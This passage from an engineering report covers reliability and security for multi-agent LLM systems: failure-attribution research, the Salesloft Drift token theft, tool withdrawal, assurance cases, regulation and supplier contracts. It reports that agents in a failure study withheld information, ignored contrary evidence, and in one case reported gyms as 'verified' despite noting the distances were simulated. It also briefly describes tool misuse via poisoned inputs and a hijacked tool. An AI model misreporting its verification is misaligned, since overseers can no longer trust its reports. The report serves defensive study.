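| Specification and design | Disobeying the task, disobeying the role, repeating steps, losing the history, not knowing when to stop | The search agent looks for flights on the wrong day |
| Misalignment between agents | Restarting the conversation, not asking for clarification, drifting off the task, withholding information, ignoring another agent, acting against the stated reasoning | The hotel-contact agent leaves out the cancellation deadline |
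| Verification | Stopping too early, checking too little, checking wrongly | The planning agent accepts a quote for the wrong dates |

The categories can suggest repairs. Cemri and colleagues added a checking step to the prompts of AG2, a framework for building agent teams, and its accuracy on maths problems rose from 84.3% to 89%. The same approach improved ChatDev, a simulated software company, by less than one percentage point. Both systems used GPT-4o, which is now an old model.

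*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) presents Who&When, a collection of 184 failed runs for studying which agent caused each failure and at which step. Of these runs, 126 came from teams of agents that a program had assembled for each question, and 58 came from the hand-crafted system Magentic-One. The paper defines an error as decisive if correcting it, and adjusting the later steps to match, would have made the run succeed. If several errors qualify, the earliest one counts. For example, if the search agent uses a wrong date at step 3, the planning agent corrects it at step 5, and the booking agent drops the hotel at step 9, the decisive error is at step 9, because correcting the date earlier would not have made the run succeed.

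Three specialists spent 84 hours labelling the runs, and each was unsure of 15% to 30% of their first labels. Part of the difficulty is that the logs contain only what the agents wrote, not what they read. Chen and colleagues estimate that, as a result, a developer couldn't reliably identify the cause in at least 21% of these runs.

### Contrary evidence that agents ignored

The November 2026 study *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* traced errors through 95 failed runs, 88 from the Who&When dataset. In those 88, the error entered at a median of 18% of the way through the run, or about step 9 of a 50-step run. Most errors began as a poor decision or an invented fact. For instance, agents passed placeholder text such as "YOUR_GOOGLE_MAPS_API_KEY" to a tool, and the tool reported success. The error began in a tool's interface or an outside system in only 8 of the 95 runs.

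| What happened before the failure | Runs |
|---|---|
| The log contained evidence against the error | 68 of 95 (72%) |
| No agent acted on that evidence | 60 of those 68 (88%) |
| An agent or tool flagged a problem | 29 of 95 (31%) |
| A response followed, usually a retry or a new plan | 34 of 95 |
| The response removed the wrong belief or plan | 0 of those 34 |

In 41 of the 60 runs, an agent had the evidence in its input and never mentioned it, and in the other 19, an agent acknowledged it and carried on. One agent assigned to verify a list of gyms noted that the distances were "simulated" but still reported the gyms as verified. When Magentic-One's orchestrator detected that the team was going in circles, it typically changed the next action but kept the assumption that had caused the loop.

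The last row looks worse than it is because the sample includes only failed runs. If a response had removed the error, the run would often have succeeded and been left out. For the same reason, the 88% doesn't measure how often agents ignore contrary evidence in general, but it does mean that an investigator can often find the contradiction in existing records.

A separate instance of Claude, Anthropic's AI model, annotated each run by reading it in full and filling in 38 fields under a written protocol, citing a line in the log for every step it named. No people annotated the same runs for comparison, but the study has two checks that don't depend on Claude's judgement. The first compares the step where Claude placed each error's origin with the decisive step that the Who&When specialists chose. The two matched exactly in 45% of the 88 runs compared and to within one step in 59%. Claude's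 step was later in 11 runs and earlier in 37, usually because a plan already contained the mistake that a later step acted on. The second check is a plain text search for crashes in all 184 original logs. Neither check tests the 72% or the 88%, which depend only on Claude's reading.

The study also suggests that restarting an agent often won't fix the problem. Restoring the agent's own state to just before the error would have been enough in 35 runs. In 56 runs, the error came from the plan, the instructions or a stopping rule, so the restored agent would have repeated it. Claude judged that an independent checker reading the unused evidence could have caught 74% of the errors, but nobody re-ran the jobs with one.

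Claude labelled 44 runs with MAST's "incorrect verification". The failures in these runs had five kinds of origin, including a wrong decision in 16 runs, an invention in 16 and a corrupted handoff in 6. A company that responded to the label by adding another verifier would still have to decide what the verifier should read.

### A provider's failure that looked like an agent's mistake

The text search found a failure that neither kind of label describes. Magentic-One's orchestrator regularly sends its model a request to update a progress ledger, which lists what the team has done and what remains. In 26 of the 58 hand-crafted runs (45%), the model provider's content filter rejected one of these requests, and the orchestrator crashed. In 25 of the 26, the experiment script then printed a "FINAL ANSWER" that no agent had produced. None of the 126 runs by automatically assembled teams crashed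 this way.

The Who&When labels attribute 4 of those 25 failures to the orchestrator and the other 21 to other agents, mostly the one that browses the web. An engineer who followed the labels would have worked on the browsing agent while the filter kept stopping runs. A program that learned to attribute failures to the browsing agent would also have scored well.

The browsing agent may have made mistakes in these runs. But Who&When defines a mistake as decisive only if correcting it would have led to success, and no correction would have helped if the filter still stopped the run. A correction might have changed the text enough to get past the filter, but only re-running the jobs could show whether it would have.

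The travel company depends on its model provider in the same way. The provider's filter might reject a customer's question about flying with a hunting rifle while the planning agent is halfway through a search. The harness should record "stopped by the model provider" and tell the customer that the search did not finish. It should never present the last offer it holds as the agent's choice. The log also needs a field naming the agent or program that wrote each final answer, which is easy to forget because the answer normally comes from an agent.

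### How accurately programs find the responsible step

In 2025, the best method that Zhang and colleagues tried named the right agent in 53.5% of runs, and the best result for naming the exact step was 14.2%. Methods have improved a lot since then. The table shows how often three methods from 2026 found the exact step on Who&When, where runs average about 9 steps for the assembled teams and about 52 for Magentic-One.

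| Method | Model | Knows the correct answer | Assembled teams | Magentic-One |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bakish and colleagues, August | Claude Opus 5 | No | 55.2% | 29.3% |
| Guo and colleagues, October | Jev | No | 54.0% | 31.0% |
| Luo and colleagues, November | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Yes | 52.4% | 32.8% |

The scores in the last column correspond to 17, 18 and 19 of the 58 runs, so the differences are too small to justify preferring one method. The content filter had also stopped 26 of the 58 runs.

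All three methods reorganise the log before judging it. In *Adaptive Influence Graphs for Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems*, Bakish, Dudai and colleagues (2026) have a model map which results later steps inherited and then work backwards through the map. On the assembled teams' runs, the same model reading the plain log scored 46.4%. In *BLADE*, Guo, Long and Zhang (2026) check whether each agent used its sources faithfully. In one run, a program correctly found that Braintree and Honolulu were the farthest apart, but the next agent misread the result as Honolulu and Quincy. A map of which steps used which outputs would connect both steps to the wrong answer, but comparing the two texts shows that the second agent introduced the error. Adding this comparison raised accuracy by 2.4 to 3.4 percentage points over the map alone, and the whole method cost about $1.90 for 1,228 runs.

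Accuracy falls further on longer jobs. In *CoLFA*, Luo, Ling and Fang (2026) also tested 1,140 runs that averaged 156 steps, without giving the models the correct answers. Their method found the exact step in at most 23.6% of runs and came within five steps in 36.2%. The same models found the exact step in about 1% of runs when given the whole log at once.

Some benchmarks give much higher scores, which may come from clues that real failures lack. Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, examined Who&When Pro, a newer collection in which experimenters inserted the errors. In runs by one game-playing agent, the written reasoning stopped right after the inserted error in 310 of 311 cases. A rule that picked the last step with any reasoning, whatever it said, was therefore right 99.7% of the time. Models trained on these runs also scored at least 99.7%, but lost 31 to 99 points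 when Xu and Gao added reasoning after the error. Models not trained on them lost at most 9 points. Xu and Gao did not audit the original Who&When.

At these levels, an engineer can use an attribution program to choose where to start reading, but the travel company shouldn't use it to decide which supplier to drop. The company can suspend a suspect tool before anyone has found the cause of the failure, and restore it if the tool didn't cause it.

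### The theft of Drift's access tokens

A tool can also become dangerous while it is working normally. Drift is an AI chat agent that many companies put on their websites. Its maker, Salesloft, held access tokens that connected Drift to customers' accounts in other services, such as Salesforce, where companies keep sales and support records. Anyone with a copy of a token could enter the connected account without using Drift.

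Salesloft confirmed that intruders had access to its development platform between March and June 2025 and stole the tokens, according to McDermott's *Salesloft Drift supply chain attack leads to widespread data theft*. Google's advisory, *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025), made the scale of the theft public on 26 August. The thieves had copied data from Salesforce accounts from 8 August to at least 18 August. In Enterprise Security Tech's *Google Warns of Massive Salesforce Data Heist via Salesloft Drift Integration*, Austin Larsen of Google counts over 700 "potentially impacted organizations", but fewer may have lost data.

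Customers learned of the problem late and in pieces. On 20 August, Salesloft reported a security issue and asked customers to reconnect Drift to Salesforce, which would cancel the old tokens. The notice did not mention any theft (Krebs on Security, 2025). The internet company Cloudflare (2025) writes that it learned on 23 August that the breach affected it and its customers. On 28 August, Larsen and colleagues widened their warning from the Salesforce connection to every token stored in Drift or connected to it. A customer who had followed only the first notice could have left other tokens in place for eight more days.

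The main thefts were probably over by the time the first notice went out. Test calls to the chat agent would not have revealed them, because the thieves didn't need to change its replies. Alerts on unusual logins and large exports from Salesforce would have been more likely to detect the thefts, and narrower permissions would have reduced the amount of data the thieves could take.

### Withdrawing a tool in order

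If a supplier announces that it is closing, the travel company has time to choose a replacement before it switches. The order of steps below is for a tool that the company no longer trusts. Suppose the calendar plugin's supplier reports a break-in.

1. Stop the calls. The harness blocks the plugin and removes it from the records agent's tool list, and customers receive their itineraries by email. A request already on its way may still take effect, so the harness lists those for an employee to check instead of repeating them.

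2. Revoke the credentials. Blocking calls doesn't stop a thief who uses a stolen token directly. The company cancels every token the plugin held, at the service that issued it, after noting each token's identifier and permissions for the later search. In the Drift case, Field Effect reports that Salesloft revoked all connections to Salesforce on 20 August and that Salesforce then disabled its integrations with Salesloft's products. The travel company shouldn't count on its suppliers to do this.

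3. Preserve the logs. Employees copy the company's own records and the calendar service's access logs to a place the plugin can't reach, before automatic deletion removes them and before anyone uninstalls the plugin. The Drift thieves deleted the jobs they had used for their queries, but the logs survived, according to thenote.app's *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift*, a summary of Google's advisory.

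4. Find the affected results. The search should start from the earliest date on which an intruder could have had access, which for Drift was months before the first notice. It has to cover both the information the plugin supplied and the information it could read. For the first, the company follows the records from each reply to the agents that received it. For the second, it searches the exposed data for passwords and tokens that open other systems. Cloudflare found 104 of its own access tokens in the stolen support records, as Decipher's *Cloudflare Details Salesloft Drift Breach* (2025) reports.

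5. Undo or compensate. The company can delete a false calendar entry, and it can refund a customer who missed a flight because of one. It can't recall a stolen itinerary. Larsen warned in a separate post that the thieves might already have taken data before the revocation, and advised companies to replace any keys or passwords they found exposed. Cloudflare replaced all 104 tokens, although it had seen no suspicious use of them, and told the affected customers.

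6. Replace the tool. A new calendar plugin goes through the same review as any other candidate, and the records agent's notes about the old one have to go. If the company wants the old supplier back, it should first learn how the intruder got in and issue new tokens with fewer permissions. Until then, emailed itineraries are a tolerable substitute.

The Drift thieves were looking for passwords and keys that customers had pasted into support tickets. The travel company's call logs could attract thieves for the same reason, so the harness should remove card numbers, passwords and tokens before it saves anything.

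## Showing that an integration is reliable and safe enough

Somebody who didn't build the travel company's system has to decide whether it may charge real customers. That could be the manager who signs the release, an auditor, or a business customer that wants to book its staff's trips through the system. An assurance case supports this decision with a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptable for a stated use. It also lists the argument's assumptions and the events that would make it invalid. Test results alone aren't enough, because the reader can't tell whether the tests cover the failures that matter.

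### An assurance case for the payment step

The claim has to be narrow enough that evidence could disprove it. "Our payment agent is safe" is too vague. The travel company could instead claim that, for every trip a customer confirms, its system makes each payment at most once, never exceeds the approved total, pays only the airline supplier or the hotel firm, and refers any payment with an unclear outcome to an employee within a day.

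Suppose the system passed all of its fault-injection tests. The case might then look like this:

| Claim | Argument | Evidence | Assumption | Reopen the case if |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each payment happens at most once | The harness saves one idempotency key before the first attempt, and the provider ignores repeats with that key | 300 tests with a lost reply and no second charge | The live service treats keys as the test service does | The provider changes its key rules, or anyone finds a double charge |
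| No payment exceeds the approved total | The wrapper refuses larger amounts | A code review, and attempts to charge one cent too much | The approved total and the charge use the same currency | The wrapper or the confirmation screen changes |
| Money goes only to the two contracted firms | The wrapper has no argument for the payee's account | A code review, and 10 tests with false bank details | Only authorised employees can edit the stored accounts | An account changes, or the wrapper gains an argument |
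| An employee sees every unclear payment within a day | The harness lists payments without a confirmed outcome | 300 tests with a late payment | Somebody works through the list every day | An entry is more than a day old |

The first row needs a number because, even after 300 clean tests, up to about 1% of lost replies could still lead to a double charge. At 100,000 payments a year, that could mean one double charge a year if the provider loses one reply in 1,000, or ten if it loses one in 100. The manager has to decide how many are tolerable.

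A good reviewer looks for ways the case could be wrong. The second and third rows both depend on the wrapper, so one bug in it could break both. A limit that the company's bank enforces, such as a list of permitted payees, would be a separate safeguard. The reviewer can also pick ten charges from the provider's statement and ask the staff to trace each one to a customer's confirmation, a key and a version of the software. Starting from the provider's statement matters because the company's own log might omit the charges that went wrong.

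The case covers only payments. Whether the hotel room exists is a separate claim that needs its own evidence.

### What current guidance recommends

In December 2025, OWASP, an open community that publishes software security guidance, released a list of the ten main risks of agentic applications. Tool misuse is second, and TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* attributes it to ambiguous prompts, excessive privileges and poisoned inputs. Supply-chain vulnerabilities are fourth, with an exploit involving GitHub's MCP server as an example (OWASP, 2025). A reviewer can use the list to check for overlooked types of attack, but it doesn't define a passing score. OWASP's separate top ten for MCP was still in beta in June 2026, according to its project page.

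OWASP's February 2026 guide to building MCP servers is easier to test against. Cyber Compliance Watch reports that the guide requires the OAuth 2.1 login standard and isolated sessions, and forbids "token passthrough", in which a server forwards a caller's access token to another service. In September, OWASP (2026) announced an Agent Control Standard and a new edition of its top ten for language-model applications. If a supplier says it "follows OWASP", the travel company should ask which document and version it means.

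The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) started its AI Agent Standards Initiative with priorities rather than requirements. ExecutiveGov lists them as industry-led standards, open-source protocols, and research on agents' security and identity, with guidance to come later. The law firm Pillsbury thinks the initiative may eventually influence procurement and supervision in regulated industries. A supplier can't comply with a list of priorities, so a claim that a tool is "aligned with the NIST initiative" is not evidence that the tool is reliable or safe.

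Six cyber security agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom jointly issued *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* on 1 May 2026 (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026; CISA, 2026). It recommends a registry of trusted third-party components and an approved list of tools and versions. It also refers buyers to guidance on software bills of materials, which list the components inside a product.

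Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) published its *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* in January 2026 and last updated it in June. The framework recommends connecting only to trusted outside MCP servers and settling security, performance and data protection in the contract with whoever hosts them. Following it is voluntary, but organisations remain legally accountable for their agents' actions, according to Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI*.

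The two governmental documents give the travel company different advice on payments by agents. The six agencies advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. In one of their scenarios, an attacker takes over a minor tool and uses a procurement agent's excessive privileges to approve payments. IMDA accepts payments by agents if a person approves them. It describes a payroll agent from the data-privacy company Terminal 3 that can pay salaries only up to a ceiling declared before each run. Protected hardware holds the bank details, keeps them hidden from the agent, and blocks anything outside the limits.

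The travel company's wrapper uses the same idea in ordinary software. The company can reasonably argue that its booking agent has almost no discretion over money. The company should still record in the assurance case that it is departing from the six agencies' advice, so that the manager knowingly accepts the departure.

Some of the recommendations have a clear test, and others need judgement:

| Recommendation | Made by | How to check it | Kind of answer |
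|---|---|---|---|
| Agents use only approved tools and versions | Australian Signals Directorate and partners | Try to call an unlisted tool, and a listed tool in the wrong version | Yes or no |
| A person approves payments, and nothing happens if the approval system fails | IMDA | Attempt a payment without approval, then with the approval system switched off | Yes or no |
| Servers do not pass on callers' tokens | OWASP | Send a test token and look for it in requests to the next service | Yes or no |
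| The operator can return to a known good version | Australian Signals Directorate and partners | Restore the old version and rerun the ordinary tests | Yes or no |
| Agents call the right tools with the right inputs, in the right order | IMDA | Run varied tasks many times | A failure rate |
| Components come from trusted sources | Australian Signals Directorate and partners | Read the record of who checked each one | Judgement |
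| Tool descriptions avoid persuasive language | Australian Signals Directorate and partners | Read them | Judgement |

Requiring human approval is little evidence that an integration is safe if people approve actions without reading them. IMDA therefore recommends tracking how often people reject or change a proposed action and how long they take to respond.

Outside testers can do some of these checks. In one of IMDA's case studies, the consultancy Knovel Engineering tested an agent system at City Developments Limited, a property company. The testers logged in to seven accounts with restricted access and asked increasingly indirect questions about data each account wasn't allowed to see. For instance, they used an account with access only to property data to ask about a hotel's revenue. They then compared the replies with those authorised accounts received. This can reveal leaks that a review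 of the written access rules would miss.

An organisation can also decide that it doesn't have enough evidence yet. When Singapore's government technology agency, GovTech, gave its developers two coding assistants in October 2025, it allowed no MCP servers. It first built central logging and a restricted environment, then began admitting approved servers, starting with the one for the design program Figma.

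### Who is legally responsible

Unlike this guidance, the EU's AI Act is binding. It places most of the duties for a high-risk AI system on the provider, which is usually the company that develops the system and sells it or puts it into use under its own name. High-risk uses include screening job applicants but not booking holidays, so the rules below wouldn't apply to the travel company's booking system. They would apply if the company built agents to rank applicants for its call centre.

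They could also apply if the company bought a general-purpose assistant and used it for that ranking, because changing the product's purpose would make the company the provider of a high-risk system. The original seller would have to help the company comply, unless the seller had clearly ruled out high-risk use.

The amended Article 25(4) of the EU AI Act, as given on the European Commission's *Article 25* page, requires the provider of a high-risk system to have a written agreement with any third party that supplies a model, tool, service, component or process for it. The agreement must specify the information, capabilities, technical access and other help that the provider needs to comply with the Act. The Commission's AI Office may publish voluntary template terms for these agreements.

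The rule exempts third parties that make a tool available to the public under a free and open-source licence, unless the tool is a general-purpose AI model. The exemption does not extend to the provider of the system that uses the tool. An applicant-ranking system, for example, has to meet the same requirements whether its document reader comes from a large company or a volunteer.

These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The European Union postponed them in the Digital Omnibus on AI, a set of amendments adopted in 2026, because standards and national authorities weren't ready. They now apply from 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already need safety approval under other EU laws, such as some medical devices.

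Agents make the rule on written agreements hard to follow. Schnurr (2026), in *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain*, gives the example of an agent that contacts a web service only at runtime. The service's owner may not know that a high-risk system is using it, and the system's provider may have nobody to sign an agreement with. The open-source exemption rarely helps, because few free-to-use services have an open-source licence.

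Schnurr proposes limiting the duty to suppliers that have a direct contract for the high-risk system. Each of them would obtain the necessary information from its own suppliers. This would spare a search engine from negotiating with thousands of unknown users. However, the provider of the high-risk system would keep all its duties without any right to information from that search engine, so the provider would have to test the service from outside or stop using it for high-risk decisions. The proposal isn't law, and it appeared in a series that received support or input from Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft, which could benefit from narrower duties.

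The EU's rules for the financial sector are stricter and already apply. The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has covered banks, insurers, payment firms and most other financial companies since 17 January 2025. They remain fully responsible for complying with the law when they use an outside technology supplier, and they must keep a register of their technology contracts. Article 30 lists terms that those contracts must contain. If the supplier supports a critical or important function, these include:

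- measurable service levels
- notice of developments that could seriously affect the service
- rights of access, inspection and audit
- an exit plan with a transition period

Under the AI Act, the provider and supplier have to work out for themselves what their agreement should contain. DORA lists what financial companies' agreements with their technology suppliers should contain. The travel company isn't a financial company, but it can use that list when it negotiates with the hotel firm.

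### What a supplier contract can secure

The hotel agent is the tool that the travel company can inspect least, so its contract matters most. The two firms might agree on these terms:

| Subject | What the hotel firm promises | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Changes | 30 days' notice of a new model, tool or supplier behind its agent, and same-day notice of urgent security fixes | One of its own suppliers changes something without telling it |
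| Service level | At least 99.5% of confirmed bookings exist in the hotel's own system | A customer still arrives to find no room |
| Incidents | A report within 24 hours of suspected access to data or tokens, naming what is affected | The firm takes months to notice the intruder |
| Test access | A test copy of the agent that runs the live version | The test copy has simpler data and less traffic |

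Many service providers guarantee only uptime in their contracts. A 99.9% guarantee allows about 43 minutes of outage in a 30-day month but sets no limit on wrong answers. The travel company already looks up each booking reference before it pays, so it can measure false confirmations without extra lookups.

The contract should also state who pays for losses caused by a mistake. If the hotel firm charges €2 for each booking and refunds that fee after a mistake, the refund won't cover a €200 replacement room.

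Schnurr recommends that suppliers send information the customer wouldn't know to ask for, such as news of an update that changes the risks, and answer specific requests when the customer investigates a problem. The incident clause should also cover problems that the hotel firm discovers through its other customers. In the Drift case, a clause requiring the supplier to name the exposed tokens might have helped customers who learned of the theft in stages.

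The travel company can record what it sent to the hotel agent and what came back, but only the hotel firm can record what its agent did in between. The contract should therefore have a separate clause on logs, specifying which of these records the firm keeps, for how long, and how quickly it will share them.

The travel company can borrow wording from the amended Article 25 when it asks the hotel firm for test access and documentation. When a seller has to help a new provider under that article, the help includes technical documentation, information about known limitations and failure modes, and targeted access for testing and validation. The law doesn't require the hotel firm to give the travel company any of this.

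A small buyer often can't negotiate, and a large payment provider will usually offer only its standard terms. IMDA advises organisations to reconsider whether a deployment fits their risk tolerance if the contract has gaps. They could use another supplier, build the tool themselves, or keep sensitive data away from the supplier's tool. For example, if the hotel firm refuses to give notice of changes, the travel company could let its agent quote prices and have an employee make the bookings.

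### When a volunteer maintains the tool

The company can't get any of these terms if the calendar plugin is one person's spare-time project. Open-source licences usually disclaim any warranty, and the maintainer has no obligation to fix faults or answer the company's messages. The European Commission's *Recital 89* encourages developers of open-source tools to document their work in standard ways, but does not require it.

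The open-source licence gives the company the right to copy and change the code, which the hotel firm will never grant. An employee can take responsibility for the plugin, keep a reviewed copy with all its libraries, watch for reported flaws and write repairs. It makes sense to offer those repairs and the company's tests to the maintainer, because otherwise the employee has to add them again to every new release.

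The company could also pay the maintainer, or a firm that supports open-source software, for help. That might secure an agreed response time or early warning of changes. It shouldn't send the maintainer a long security questionnaire without offering to pay for the work. If the company can't repair the plugin itself or find someone else who will, emailed itineraries are a better choice for anything important.

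The open-source exemption covers the plugin that the maintainer publishes. If the maintainer also runs a paid calendar service that the plugin connects to, that service probably falls outside the exemption, and the company should treat it as a separate supplier.

### The case for and against certification

Without certificates, every customer of the hotel firm has to examine the same agent, and the firm has to answer the same questions each time. An independent certifier could examine it once for all of them. The certifier could also see material that the firm wouldn't show its customers, such as source code or unfixed flaws. Schnurr suggests a similar role for trusted third parties, which would check confidential information and pass only their conclusions to the customer.

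The main objection is that a certificate describes a version that may soon be replaced. The MCP servers in Ameur and colleagues' pilot were updated about once every six weeks on average. At that pace, a certifier that examined a tool once a year would check only one of every eight or nine versions, though less popular tools may change less often.

One option is to certify an exact set of files, identified by their hash. The certificate lapses as soon as the files change, so nobody can mistake the new version for the old one. This works for the calendar plugin but not for the hotel agent, because nobody outside the hotel firm can check the agent's files.

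A certifier could instead examine how the supplier reviews code, protects its accounts, announces changes and handles incidents. These practices change more slowly than the software, so the certificate would stay relevant longer. But it wouldn't show that any particular release works, and it could miss the rest of the delivery route, such as the marketplace through which the fake Claude Code extension reached Cursor's users.

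Another answer is to require a new assessment only after a significant change. Under the transition rule for high-risk systems in the EU's amendments, a type of system already on the market before the new rules apply can stay there without additional certification as long as its design remains unchanged. If the design changes significantly, the provider must comply in full. This avoids a new assessment for every small repair, but someone has to decide whether a supplier's update counts as significant. It also gives providers a reason to postpone improvements, much as pinning can keep an old flaw in place.

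The most durable option is to certify the limits around the tool. For example, a new version of the hotel agent doesn't change which accounts the payment wrapper can pay. An assessor could examine the wrapper, the permissions and the approval step, and repeat the work only when the travel company changes one of them. The company controls those changes, so it knows when the certificate no longer applies.

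If the hotel firm presents a certificate, the travel company should check its scope, date and version before relying on it. A recent certificate that covers the firm's account security could replace a long questionnaire on that subject, but it provides little evidence about whether the version of the agent running tonight will confirm a real room in Oslo.
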